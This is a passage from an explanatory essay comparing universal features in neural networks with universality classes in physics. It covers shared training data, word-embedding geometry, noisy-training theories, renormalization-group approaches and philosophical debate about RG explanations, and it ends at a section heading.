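Two networks that learn all the same modes can still have different individual neurons, because the data determine the hidden layer only up to a rotation. Saxe and colleagues compared networks that started from different small random weights and found that the neurons responded differently, but the similarities between items were nearly identical. Networks that started from large weights also gave the same outputs as each other, but their similarities between items differed, so shared data do not guarantee matching similarities even in this simple case. The researchers proved that the similarities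 must match if both networks solve the task with the smallest possible weights.

van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, found a similar contrast in networks with nonlinear units. They modelled how two inputs move relative to each other in the hidden layer during training. For small starting weights, their theory predicts that

(distance in the hidden layer)² ∝ (distance between inputs) × (distance between target outputs)

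Two inputs with the same target should therefore end up with the same representation, whatever the architecture. The architecture affects the constant of proportionality. When the starting weights are large, the final distance between representations depends on the weights' random values instead of the target outputs. With two constants fitted for each network, the theory matched the training of several architectures on two inputs quite well. It matched training on two digits from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten numerals, only qualitatively.

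### Edges in photographs

The edge filters in the first layer of vision models are a well-known example from real data. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to rebuild small patches of natural photographs from a few active units at a time. Without any labels, it learned filters for edges at particular positions and angles. Huh and colleagues cite this work when they note that such filters are common in artificial and biological vision.

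Photographs contain many edges, so a network limited to a few active units can describe a patch well if it has a unit for each kind of edge. A linear autoencoder without that limit would instead learn the directions of greatest variance in the same patches, which are waves that extend across the whole patch. The same photographs can therefore produce different features if the training objective changes.

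### Months, years and places in text

Researchers can calculate some of the shared structure in language models from word counts. These models tend to arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces both patterns to how often words occur near each other.

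They start from word2vec, an older method that learns an embedding for each word from these co-occurrences alone. For words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that they occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate frequencies. The normalised co-occurrence is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

If two words occur together 1.5 times as often as they would by chance, M is 0.4, which is close to their pointwise mutual information of ln 1.5, or 0.405. In 2025 Karkada and three other researchers showed that word2vec approximately learns the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the matrix of these M values, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. One can therefore approximate the embeddings from the counts without training a network.

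A vocabulary of four seasons shows where the circle comes from. Suppose M is 0.6 for a season with itself, 0.1 for neighbouring seasons and −0.3 for opposite ones:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Spring | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Summer | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Autumn | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The largest eigenvalue is 0.9, and it has two eigenvectors, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). A two-dimensional embedding therefore puts winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). These points lie on a circle in the order of the seasons. Training from another random seed might rotate the circle but would not change the order.

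The result depends on a symmetry in the table, where each entry is determined only by how far apart two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues found that the months in English Wikipedia approximately have this symmetry. They proved that, under this symmetry, the embedding consists of waves around the year. In these data, the slowest waves are the strongest. The once-a-year wave gives the circle, and the twice-a-year wave bends it into a saddle. Unlike months, calendar years do not repeat, so they form an open curve with ripples. For places, the theory predicts patterns that vary slowly across a map.

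The predicted shapes and relative strengths of the waves matched well with both embeddings calculated from Wikipedia and the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, a transformer with two billion parameters. The theory did not usually predict the waves' absolute size. The theory also assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, which is false for the Wikipedia data, though a weaker assumption leads to the same shapes.

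Some departures from the theory also came from the data. The curve for historical years in the Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years. The architecture alone gives no reason to expect kinks at those dates.

Related work extends this approach to other kinds of concept. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that average co-occurrence falls as two words get farther apart in a taxonomy, and derives a hierarchical arrangement of concepts from this pattern. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses simplified next-word prediction models and describes concepts as principal components of the training data's statistics.

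### Removing the links between months

Karkada and colleagues then tested whether the circle depends on how often the months occur together. In the matrix M for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia, they set the entry for every pair of months to zero, the value for words that occur together as often as chance predicts. This changed 144 of 625 million entries. They calculated new 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the altered matrix.

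The months still formed a circle in the correct order. The researchers had left May out when choosing the directions to plot, because it is also a common verb. The dot products between the months' embeddings were also close to the co-occurrences the researchers had removed.

The missing information was still present in the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and words such as "beach" and "hurricane" are also seasonal. Thousands of such associations contribute to the strongest eigenvectors, so editing a few entries hardly affects them. This result depends on the embeddings having a limited number of dimensions. In the simplest version of the theory, embeddings with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the edited zeros exactly.

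To check this explanation, the researchers built a much smaller matrix from the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal helper words, again without the links between months. The circle returned, but not when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season. The reconstruction error fell roughly with the square root of the number of helper words, so four times as many would roughly halve it. Seasonal words worked better than random ones.

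This is good evidence that the circle in word embeddings comes from a regularity spread across the vocabulary. It also suggests why models trained on different collections of text might agree, since the collections can differ in many word pairs and still share a seasonal pattern.

The test is weaker evidence about language models. Karkada and colleagues describe the change as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but they changed only the counts for pairs of months in the matrix. Removing the sentences would also have changed how often each month occurs near words such as "ski". They also did not retrain a language model on altered text. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) discusses a closer test, in which researchers edited the corpus itself. Analogies such as "king" − "man" + "woman" ≈ "queen" persist in word embeddings even after researchers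 remove the word pairs involved from the text.

### Pressures other than the data

Data often leave several solutions open. Huh and colleagues give three reasons why networks might still converge.

Huh and colleagues' multitask argument is that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few. A network that only has to distinguish animals from plants can give a canary and a salmon the same activations, but not if it also has to predict which of them can fly. Training on more varied data adds constraints in the same way, and Huh and colleagues regard predicting the next word as many tasks in one. However, more tasks determine which information a network must keep, not how the network must arrange that information. A rotation of the hidden layer preserves all the information, and the next layer can adjust to it.

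According to the capacity argument, larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one, while small networks may settle on different approximations. Networks trained on modular addition partly support this, since a wide network can contain every frequency while a narrow one misses some. But a larger network can also fit the same data in more ways.

Huh and colleagues therefore add a simplicity argument, suggesting that deep networks favour simple fits and that larger networks do so more strongly. Part of this preference comes from deliberate choices, such as a penalty on large weights, and part from the training method. The proof by Saxe and colleagues gives an exact example, if small weights count as simple. It also shows that the preference is necessary for agreement, because their networks with larger weights fitted the data equally well and still disagreed.

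The theoretical paper *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) treats the diversity of tasks as the main cause of convergence, provided that the tasks together cover all the underlying variables. Huh and colleagues expect limits on energy and computing power to encourage specialised shortcuts, but the 2024 paper suggests that such limits could remove unnecessary activity and make networks more alike.

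Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, asks when models of nearly the same process must have similar internal states. For example, a machine with two states can output 0, 1, 0, 1 repeatedly, and a machine with four states can do the same less efficiently. Merging the four states in pairs gives the two-state machine, which is the common core of both. Cifuentes proves that models do not always share such a core, even approximately, if their hidden states can have any form. They do share one if the states are vectors that change by linear maps, or if the last state, action and output determine the next state. For these two types, under certain conditions, the smallest models of similar processes are also similar. These proofs help to explain convergence only if real networks contain models of these types and training finds versions close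 to the smallest.

Networks also resemble each other because people build them in similar ways. Most large language models are transformers, and their developers train them with similar optimisers (the programs that adjust the weights) on overlapping web text. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often aim for human-like performance, and that designs suited to the available hardware are more likely to succeed. Ten such models that share a feature are therefore not ten independent tests of whether it is universal.

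### Changing the data or the architecture

If shared data explain shared features, changing the data should change the features, while changing the architecture should matter less. But the examples above show that not every change to the data would change the features. Reducing the covariance in the autoencoder from 1 to 0.5 would not change the direction it learns, but reversing its sign would. Removing the links between months left the circle intact, so a stronger test would remove the seasonal pattern from the whole corpus and retrain the model.

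Comparisons across architectures support the second prediction for some features. Representations of the months form a circle both in a transformer and when researchers factorise a table of word counts. Van Rossem and Saxe cite vision studies from 2021 and 2023 as evidence that data may matter more than a model's design. Those studies covered convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process images quite differently.

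But the design of a model affects its features too. Gemma 2 2B receives text in units called tokens. Each digit of a year is a separate token, so the model's activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar. Its strongest pattern for the names of US states distinguishes two-token names, such as "New York", from one-token names. Karkada and colleagues left this pattern out before comparing the model with a map. Another model that divides text in the same way might share both quirks, and researchers could mistake them for knowledge about history or geography.

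The stitching and modular addition results also fit this explanation, though they do not isolate the effect of data. ImageNet and Places365 both consist of photographs with similar edges, which would make early layers interchangeable. In modular addition with a prime n, the data favour no frequency, just as the identity covariance matrix favours no direction, so the frequencies a network learns depend on the random seed.

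The effects of data and architecture can be compared directly by training two architectures on each of two datasets, with several seeds per combination. Suppose 80% of features match between seeds when architecture and data are the same. If the rate falls to 75% with a different architecture and to 40% with different data, the data matter more for those particular changes. Architecture could matter more if the datasets were two random halves of Wikipedia and one of the architectures could not use word order. Anyone claiming that data matter more than architecture therefore has to specify how much each changed.

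## Flow to a fixed point as the explanation

Shared data can explain why networks agree, but physicists explain shared exponents differently, by showing that repeated coarse-graining takes different systems to the same fixed point. Nobody has yet shown that separately trained networks come to share features in this way, although several theories supply part of the argument. A complete one would need:

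- a defined transformation that turns one description of a network into another and that researchers can apply repeatedly
- a fixed point that many different networks reach
- a short list of relevant parameters, with all other differences between networks shrinking
- a quantity that the theory predicts before anyone measures it

Training is a repeated step that often settles on an end point, but that alone doesn't require an explanation from the renormalization group. A hot and a lukewarm cup of coffee both end up at room temperature and keep no trace of their starting temperatures, and the temperature of the room is enough to explain the result. Similarly, if training erases a network's starting weights and the data determine where it ends up, the fixed point is only the mechanism by which shared data produce shared features.

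Another difference is that a magnet must be tuned close to its critical temperature to show its critical exponents, whereas curve detectors form in ordinary training runs. A fixed point that explains curve detectors would have to attract networks without fine-tuning, much as the bell curve attracts sums of random numbers once the mean is subtracted.

### Two inputs and two learning rates

Van Rossem and Saxe derive their formula for the distance between two inputs in a hidden layer from a simple model. The model divides the network into an encoder, which turns inputs into hidden activations, and a decoder, which turns those activations into outputs. If the two inputs have similar activations, both parts are roughly linear between them. In one dimension, the encoder multiplies the distance between the inputs by a slope a, and the decoder multiplies the result by a slope b. The architecture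 affects the model only through two time constants, τ_h for the encoder and τ_y for the decoder. A part with a larger time constant learns more slowly.

Gradient descent changes each slope in proportion to the other, and as a result τ_h a² − τ_y b² stays the same throughout training. If both slopes start near zero, τ_h a² and τ_y b² must be almost equal at the end. Training stops when abΔx = Δy, where Δx is the distance between the inputs and Δy is the distance between their target outputs. Combining the two equations gives the squared distance in the hidden layer:

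(aΔx)² = √(τ_y/τ_h) Δx Δy

One can also calculate how much the starting weights matter. Suppose that Δx = 0.5, Δy = 1, the time constants are equal and the decoder slope starts at zero. The theory then gives:

| Starting encoder slope | Final squared distance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.501 |
| 0.2 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 4.06 |

Doubling a small starting slope changes the outcome by less than 1%, but doubling a large one more than triples the outcome. For small slopes, the remaining influence of the start is proportional to the square of the slope. In a network with ten layers on each side of the hidden layer, shrinking all the starting weights by 10% would reduce this influence to about 12% of its previous value.

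Van Rossem and Saxe cannot calculate the time constants from the architecture, so they fitted them for each architecture at Δx = 0.5 and Δy = 1. They then predicted the final distance for inputs up to 1.5 apart and targets between 0 and 1 apart. The fit did not use those other distances, so the theory meets the requirement of an advance prediction, at least for two inputs.

Another experiment, more closely related to features, used small images of a blob plus a signal indicating whether to report the blob's horizontal or vertical position. When the target does not depend on one of these positions, Δy is zero for images that differ only in that position, so the theory predicts that the network's representations of them will merge. A five-layer network did merge them when its starting weights were small, but it still represented both positions when its starting weights were large.

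The theory works less well with more inputs. In the XOR task, a network has to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. According to the theory, the network's representations of the two cases with output 0 should merge, as should those of the two cases with output 1. A 20-layer network merged both pairs, but a two-layer network merged only one. For the first 100 MNIST digits, the correlation between predicted and measured distances between representations was 0.70, but it fell to 0.51 when pairs of images of the same digit were excluded. Van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend the approach to larger datasets.

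Their work gives a reason why architecture might matter little. It is compatible with the shared-data explanation, because the formula for the fixed point includes the inputs and targets.

### Noise in the training steps

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, propose a mechanism that can also erase some differences in the data. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the error from small random batches and changes the weights in steps of finite size. To a first approximation, these steps minimise

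error + (η/4) × (average squared gradient)

where η is the learning rate. The extra term matters because many sets of weights give the same error. In a linear network, one can multiply a layer's weights by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse. The network still computes the same function, but the geometry of the hidden layer changes. The error cannot favour one geometry over another, whereas the gradient term can.

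Suppose a two-layer linear network is trained on noisy labels to reproduce two independent inputs, each with variance 1. A second network has the same task, but its first input is multiplied by 10. Once both have learned the right function, only the label noise makes their gradients nonzero. The gradient term then penalises large hidden activations and large output weights. The second network can cancel the factor of 10 by making one incoming weight ten times smaller, which changes neither penalty. Both networks therefore end up with the same hidden geometry, and the linear CKA between them is 1.

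Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared weights, gives a different result. The larger input needs a smaller incoming weight, so representing it adds less to the penalty. The second network's hidden layer therefore represents the first input √10, or about 3.2, times as strongly as the second input, and CKA falls to 0.77.

Ziyin and colleagues proved the general result for linear networks of any depth that are wide enough. Each network may sit between fixed invertible matrices, which represent the rest of a larger model, and its inputs may be transformed by a different invertible matrix. Without weight decay, and as the learning rate approaches zero, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other, apart from rotation and overall scale. They also proved that this fails when weight decay alone selects the solution. When both penalties apply, the outcome lies between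 these two cases and depends on the penalties' relative strength.

The researchers summarise the mechanism as "Irreversibility enables universal representation learning." They argue that a solution containing information about its starting weights is not universal, and that noisy training destroys this information. Coarse-graining in physics is similar in that it also discards information. But weight decay erases the starting weights too, and networks trained with it still have different geometries if their inputs have different scales, so erasing the starting weights is not sufficient for universality across datasets.

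*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one nonlinear hidden layer that compute exactly the same function. Adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero, for example, changes the similarities between inputs in the hidden layer but not the output. By adding, duplicating and rescaling neurons, the researchers obtained networks with identical outputs and nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights removes this freedom and restores a unique geometry. This is compatible with the result above because Theiss and colleagues hold the function and its inputs fixed. In the two-input example, weight decay also selects one geometry for each version of the data, but the two geometries differ.

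The theorem of Ziyin and colleagues gives a fixed point that many networks share, and deep linear networks reached it in their experiments. They also found positive but imperfect alignment between two vision transformers of different sizes. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) contrasts the theoretical score of 1 with a measured value of about 0.2 in real models. It describes the measured value as CKA and credits it to Huh and colleagues, but their score of 0.16 measured shared nearest neighbours, so the theoretical and measured scores are not on the same scale.

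The same paper lists six ways to break the alignment, including weight decay, which many practical training runs use, differences in the labels, and features that appear in only one network's data. The theorem also implies that all the hidden layers of a network are equivalent. Ziyin and Chuang explain this by saying that the intermediate layers do little meaningful computation. In InceptionV1, by contrast, successive layers build curves from simpler parts. Because the theorem allows any rotation, it predicts the geometry of a layer but not which individual features the layer contains.

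### Very wide networks

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2022), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, describe something much closer to the physicists' renormalization group. Their transformation takes the statistics of one layer to those of the next. In a very wide network with random weights, the inputs to a layer's neurons roughly follow a bell curve with some variance K. If the neurons apply the function tanh, which flattens large values, and K is small, the next layer has

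K′ ≈ C(K − 2K²)

where C is the variance of the weights multiplied by the number of inputs to each neuron. At C = 1, K approaches 1/(2l) after l layers. Two networks that start with K = 0.05 and K = 0.1 differ by only about 5% after 100 layers. Replacing tanh with a sine function gives 1/l, so the exponent is the same and only the constant in front changes. ReLU belongs to another class, in which the variance stays the same from layer to layer at C = 2.

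C is a relevant parameter, since lowering it from 1 to 0.95 in the tanh network makes K fall below 0.6% of its starting value within 100 layers. The theory therefore has a transformation, fixed points, a short list of relevant parameters, and exponents that one can calculate in advance. But these results concern the size of signals in untrained networks.

Under the standard scaling, each weight changes less during training as a network gets wider, and in the infinite-width limit the hidden features do not change at all. Roberts and colleagues recover feature learning as a correction that grows with the ratio of depth to width, but their classes of activation functions cannot be used to predict which features will form. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), Greg Yang and Edward Hu described another scaling under which infinitely wide networks do learn features. Averaging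 over more neurons should then make networks with different seeds more alike, which could explain agreement between seeds but not between architectures.

*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) defines a coarse-graining step for trained networks. A kernel measures how similarly a network treats each pair of inputs, and the kernel's eigenvectors, or modes, are patterns across the inputs. The network learns the strongest modes from little data but needs much more to learn the weak ones. Each coarse-graining step removes some of the weakest modes and renumbers the rest to cover the original range. The fixed point corresponds to an infinitely wide network, and the differences from it include the effects of finite width.

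In this theory, nearly every such effect is relevant. Only effects with an explicit extra damping of the weaker modes can fade under coarse-graining, whereas in a magnet nearly all microscopic details fade. The theory still has a form of universality, since two networks can become more alike with more data. This happens because the flow gets shorter, not because it erases their differences. Coarse-graining stops at the weakest mode that the network has enough data to learn. If the strength of mode k falls as 1/k², then 100 times as much data lets the network learn ten times as many modes, so coarse-graining stops sooner and the differences have less room to grow.

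Peraza Coppola and colleagues calculate learning curves, which show how the error falls as the amount of data increases. The data and the architecture fix the modes in advance, so agreement between two learning curves would not show that training had produced the same features in both networks.

### Information that survives at a distance

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, locates the flow in the world itself. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the idea that most details of a physical system have no noticeable effect far away. For example, someone across a room can feel a heater's temperature but not the position of a particular gas molecule in it. If only a small summary of each system affects distant things, people and neural networks might learn the same summaries because little else is useful for prediction.

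Wentworth's essay *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) gives part of the mathematics. When a message passes along a chain of people who each hear only the previous person, information about the original message can stay the same or decrease, but cannot increase. In the limit of a very long chain, any information that survives is in quantities that each step passes on unchanged.

Suppose the message has two bits. Each person flips the first with a probability of 0.1% and the second with a probability of 10%. After 20 steps, the first bit's correlation with its original value is 0.96, while the second's is 0.01, so the first bit is the natural summary at this distance. After 2,000 steps, its correlation has fallen to 0.02. The natural abstraction can therefore depend on the distance, and a theorem about infinitely long chains does not determine which distance matters to a learner.

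In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner argued that Wentworth's theorems do not establish his main claims, including the claim that different learners converge. They also criticised the lack of precise definitions and experiments. Their criticism seems right about universal features. Applying the telephone theorem to neural networks requires showing that training finds the surviving quantities and represents them similarly across networks. The theorem allows a network to store temperature along one direction or to mix it with other variables.

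If the argument can be completed, it would add to the shared-data explanation rather than replace it. Different datasets would contain the same regularities partly because physical and social processes remove most details before anyone collects the data.

### What the candidates lack

| Candidate | Transformation | Fixed point | Relevant parameters | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input theory | Training | Depends on the data | Ratio of learning rates, scale of starting weights | Distances between inputs |
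| Noisy training of linear networks | Training | Same geometry for a broad class | Weight decay, labels and others | Perfect alignment |
| Random wide networks | Going to the next layer | One for each class of activation function | Variance of weights and offsets | Size of signals before training |
| Removal of weak modes | Coarse-graining | Infinitely wide network | Nearly all deviations | Learning curves |
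| Natural abstractions | Passing information on | Conserved quantities | Not specified | None for trained networks |

The candidates that most closely resemble physics do not predict learned features, and those that address learned representations use training as the transformation. One obstacle is the lack of an agreed notion of scale. In a magnet, nearby spins form natural blocks, but a language model has several possible scales, such as the length of a passage or the strength of a kernel mode, and nobody knows which, if any, would give a useful flow.

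Greenspan and colleagues want to build interpretability tools from the renormalization group, but they do not expect universality to hold in a generic network. They see no fundamental reason for the space of possible networks to contain the fixed points that universality requires. Even a coarse description of a network may need many features, and coarse-graining without a stopping point would leave only noise. They regard infinitely wide networks as a possible exception.

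They most want separation of scales, which would guarantee that changes confined to the discarded details cannot alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. Such a guarantee could hold for a single network even if no other network shared its features. The renormalization group might therefore be useful in interpretability without explaining universality.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

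The most direct test is to change the data in a way that one theory calls irrelevant. In the two-input example, one can rescale an input or a label for one network and leave the other network's data alone. The theories predict these values of linear CKA:

| Change for one network | Gradient term only | Weight decay only |
|---|---|---|
| First input × 10 | 1 | 0.77 |
| First label × 10 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

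For two data points that differ only in the first input, van Rossem and Saxe's formula agrees with weight decay, because a tenfold increase in either Δx or Δy multiplies the squared distance by 10. The formula and weight decay can give different distances for points that differ in both inputs, but unlike the gradient term, both make the geometry depend on the scale of the inputs. Ziyin and Chuang note that no experiment has yet confirmed their prediction about labels.

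Researchers could run this test on nonlinear networks, with several seeds for each version of the data and different amounts of weight decay. The exact values in the table would probably not hold, but the pattern might. If rescaling the labels had a clear effect but rescaling the inputs had no more effect than changing the seed, that would support the mechanism proposed by Ziyin and colleagues. If the geometry followed the scale of the inputs in every condition, ordinary dependence on the data would be the better explanation.

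To support the fixed-point explanation, a theory would have to identify a change to the data that alters the information available to the network, and predict that the features will stay the same anyway. The circle of months in word embeddings survived a change to the data, but only because the same information remained elsewhere in the vocabulary, so its survival is not enough to support a fixed point.

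The rate at which differences shrink is a further test. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies the slowest-fading irrelevant difference by the same factor for every member of the class. Suppose each doubling of a network's size counts as one step and the predicted factor is 0.7. If the normalised similarity matrices of two architectures start with a difference of 0.40, the next three values should be about 0.28, 0.20 and 0.14. For another pair that starts at 0.20, the difference should fall to about 0.14, 0.10 and 0.07. If the differences instead level off at a value that depends on how much the training data overlap, the data are the more likely cause of the similarity.

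Networks that differ only in their random seed would be a poor choice for this test. The similarity between two inputs is an average over neurons, so averaging alone should make random differences between wide networks of the same design shrink to about 0.71 of their previous size each time the width doubles. A common rate across different architectures trained on different data would be much stronger evidence.

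Existing comparisons of large models cannot test a predicted rate of convergence. Their agreement about nearest neighbours increases with capability, but no theory predicted how fast, and the models differ in size, data and training method at the same time. A theory should also predict which small differences between networks will grow. Researchers could then train two networks that are identical except for slightly different values of a supposedly relevant parameter, and check whether their features diverge as quickly as the theory predicts.

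## What the two claims share and whether the word misleads

Physicists and interpretability researchers both claim that many different systems are alike in some respect, and that one can ignore much of the detail that sets them apart. The similarity mostly ends there:

| | Universality classes in physics | Universal features in neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The material, the lattice and the details of short-range forces | The seed, and sometimes the architecture, data or modality |
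| What agrees | Critical exponents, some ratios of constants and the shape of certain curves | Which inputs activate a feature, and in some small networks the algorithm |
| How closely | Measured values of β in the Ising class agree with theory to within about 5% | Depends on the threshold. Two embedding models shared about 8% of their SAE features at a correlation of 0.7 |
| Conditions | Close to a continuous phase transition | After ordinary training on data with similar regularities |
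| Explanation | Flow to the same fixed point | Probably shared data and similar training |
| Known exceptions | Marginal couplings that change the exponents | Features that depend on the seed, such as the frequencies in modular addition |
| What would refute it | A reliable measurement of β = 0.40 in a three-dimensional system with short-range forces and a single-number order parameter | Strong form: one similarly trained network without the feature. Weak form: a solution outside the family, if anyone has specified the family |

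Physicists can often explain why an exception to universality occurs, as with the marginal coupling in Baxter's eight-vertex model. When a network seems to lack a common feature, researchers have no comparable theory for determining whether the network belongs to a different class or the universality claim is false.

The two claims also concern different levels of a system. The physics claim is about large-scale behaviour, which fluids and magnets share although their parts differ, whereas the claim about networks is about their parts, the features. The closest counterpart to a critical exponent would be a measure of a network's overall behaviour, such as how quickly its error falls with more data. Two networks can match on that measure and have quite different features. Taken literally, the physicists' concept gives no reason to expect networks to learn similar features.

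Treating the weights as the microscopic detail and the features as an intermediate level could make the two claims more alike. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who placed the order parameter at such a level, on scales from about 3 nanometres to 3 micrometres. But an Ising magnet has a single order parameter, and physicists can infer from the magnet's symmetry what kind of quantity to look for. SAEs produce thousands of candidate features for one layer of a language model, and no comparable rule exists for choosing among them.

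### Whether the renormalization group explains in a special way

Philosophers of science disagree about what makes the renormalization group (RG) explanatory. If it explains by identifying properties that systems share, then learned features that recur because the data recur may have the same kind of explanation.

Batterman begins by using "universality" very broadly, for any pattern that recurs in different circumstances. Rainbows always have the same spacing and relative brightness, although the raindrops differ in size and shape from one shower to the next. Explaining one rainbow from its own drops does not explain why all rainbows are alike. Curve detectors, which appear in several vision models, are universal in this broad sense.

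They are also an example of what philosophers call multiple realizability, where systems with different physical make-up can have the same higher-level property. The term describes this agreement but doesn't explain why it occurs. The idea comes mainly from the philosophy of mind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* cites a 2000 paper by Batterman as an example of the same claim in physics.

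Batterman's narrower definition, which he takes from Kadanoff, is about stability. Imagine a parameter λ that gradually turns one system into another. In a magnet, λ might be the strength of the force between second-nearest neighbours divided by that between nearest neighbours. Changing λ from 0 to 1 shifts the critical temperature, but close to the transition the magnetization still has the form

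M = a m₀(bh, cε)

where h is the external field, ε is the fractional distance from the critical temperature, and m₀ is the function that applies when λ = 0. Only the constants a, b and c depend on λ. A universality class is the set of systems that one can turn into each other in this way without changing their critical behaviour. Turning an Ising magnet into a Heisenberg magnet, whose spins can point in any direction in space, leads out of the class. For Batterman, an explanation of universality has to show why the behaviour is stable and why the classes depend on dimension and symmetry.

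A neural network can have this kind of stability without any renormalization. The autoencoder with one hidden unit, whose two inputs each had variance 2, learns the direction (1, 1) for every value of the inputs' covariance λ between 0 and 2. Swapping the two inputs leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, so the best direction has to weight them equally.

Raising the second input's variance to 3 breaks the symmetry, and the direction then depends on λ. It is 58 degrees when λ = 1 and 67.5 degrees when λ = 0.5. The data and the training objective are therefore enough to show which detail is irrelevant and which symmetry makes it irrelevant.

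### Common features or irrelevant details

*Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) applies the idea of irrelevant details to models that are obviously unrealistic. One example simulates a fluid as particles that move between the points of a hexagonal lattice. Averaged over many points, the model reproduces the parabolic speed profile of a real liquid flowing through a pipe, even though no real liquid has molecules on a hexagonal lattice. Batterman and Rice argue that the model is explanatory because we can show that the details it gets wrong make no difference, not because it shares features with real liquids.

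*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defence of their view, lists three questions that they want an explanation to answer:

- Why are the common features necessary for the behaviour? For the fluid, these features are locality, conservation and symmetry.
- Why are the remaining details irrelevant?
- Why do such different systems have these features in common?

Marc Lange raised three objections in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015). First, if the lattice model explains the liquid because both belong to the same class, the liquid should explain the model equally well, but scientists do not use it that way. Second, flowing to the same fixed point is a feature the systems have in common, so the account may be of the kind its proponents reject. Third, Lange denied that an explanation has to include why the common features are common. A symmetry can explain how a fluid behaves even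 if nobody knows why the fluid has that symmetry.

The defence is that Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern across many systems, not the behaviour of one liquid, so the question of whether the model explains the liquid or the liquid explains the model does not arise. A second argument in the defence is that without answers to the three questions, the match between the model and the liquid might be a coincidence. This is a good reason to ask why the details are irrelevant, but a less convincing reason to ask why different systems share the relevant features, since one can trust the lattice model without knowing why real fluids conserve momentum.

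Alexander Reutlinger, another philosopher, agrees with Lange that RG explanations work by citing common features. Batterman replies that citing dimension and symmetry is not enough, because an explanation must show why these properties matter and others don't. Lange is probably right that a shared fixed point counts as a common feature, although finding it takes a calculation. But Batterman's demand is especially important for neural networks. A fluid and a magnet have so little in common that dimension and symmetry stand out. Two large language models often have the same general architecture, similar optimisers and much of the same training text, so citing a common feature explains little until someone shows which similarities matter.

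### Three types of explanation

Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, imagines a traveller in a country where every family's youngest child sleeps with their head lower than their feet. One family says that it makes the child taller, another that it increases intelligence, and another that it keeps the head cool. Each answer may account for one family, but together they do not explain why all the families do it. Franklin therefore distinguishes three types of explanation, which also apply to neural networks:

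| Type | Fluids and magnets | Curve detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Derive each system's exponents separately | Trace how each network learned them |
| Common | Identify shared properties and show that they are sufficient | Show that certain regularities in photographs and a type of training are sufficient |
| Abstract | Show that descriptions flow to one fixed point and that they represent real systems | Show the same for descriptions of real networks |

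Shared data can provide an explanation of the common type. The explanation is complete for the one-unit autoencoder, because the covariance matrix and the training objective determine its feature. Karkada and colleagues give a nearly complete one for the circle of months in word embeddings. For the curve detectors in InceptionV1, there is only a plausible outline. Franklin points out that neither the common nor the abstract type requires the mathematics of the renormalization group, so an explanation from shared data is not inferior for lacking it.

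Physics has gaps here too. Franklin argues that methods based on blocks of spins derive exponents for one representative model in each class, without showing that the details of the other members are irrelevant. He prefers field theory, which starts from a general formula for the energy of the order parameter, but he admits that physicists cannot in practice write descriptions that include all the distinguishing details. Batterman objects that the general formula already contains the dimension and symmetry, so starting from it assumes the universality that needs explaining. He thinks the block methods supply the missing step. If both criticisms are right, the case that a particular fluid belongs to the Ising class depends heavily on measurements of that fluid.

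*Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) argues that RG cannot answer Batterman and Rice's three questions by itself. One of them is why different systems share the relevant features. RG can show that dimension matters, but not why a fluid and a magnet both extend in three dimensions. For neural networks, the corresponding question is why separate datasets contain the same regularities, and answering it requires facts about the world that the data describe.

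Philosophers also dispute whether RG explanations differ in kind from ordinary causal ones. Many regard them as noncausal, meaning that they explain through mathematical structure instead of causes. Sullivan challenges this view in *Universality Caused*. In *Universality Reduced*, Franklin (2019) argues that we can trace the RG explanation to lower-level facts but should still keep it. An explanation from shared data is clearly causal, because the data change the weights. If Sullivan is right, this does not distinguish it from an RG explanation.

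### How papers from 2026 word the hypothesis

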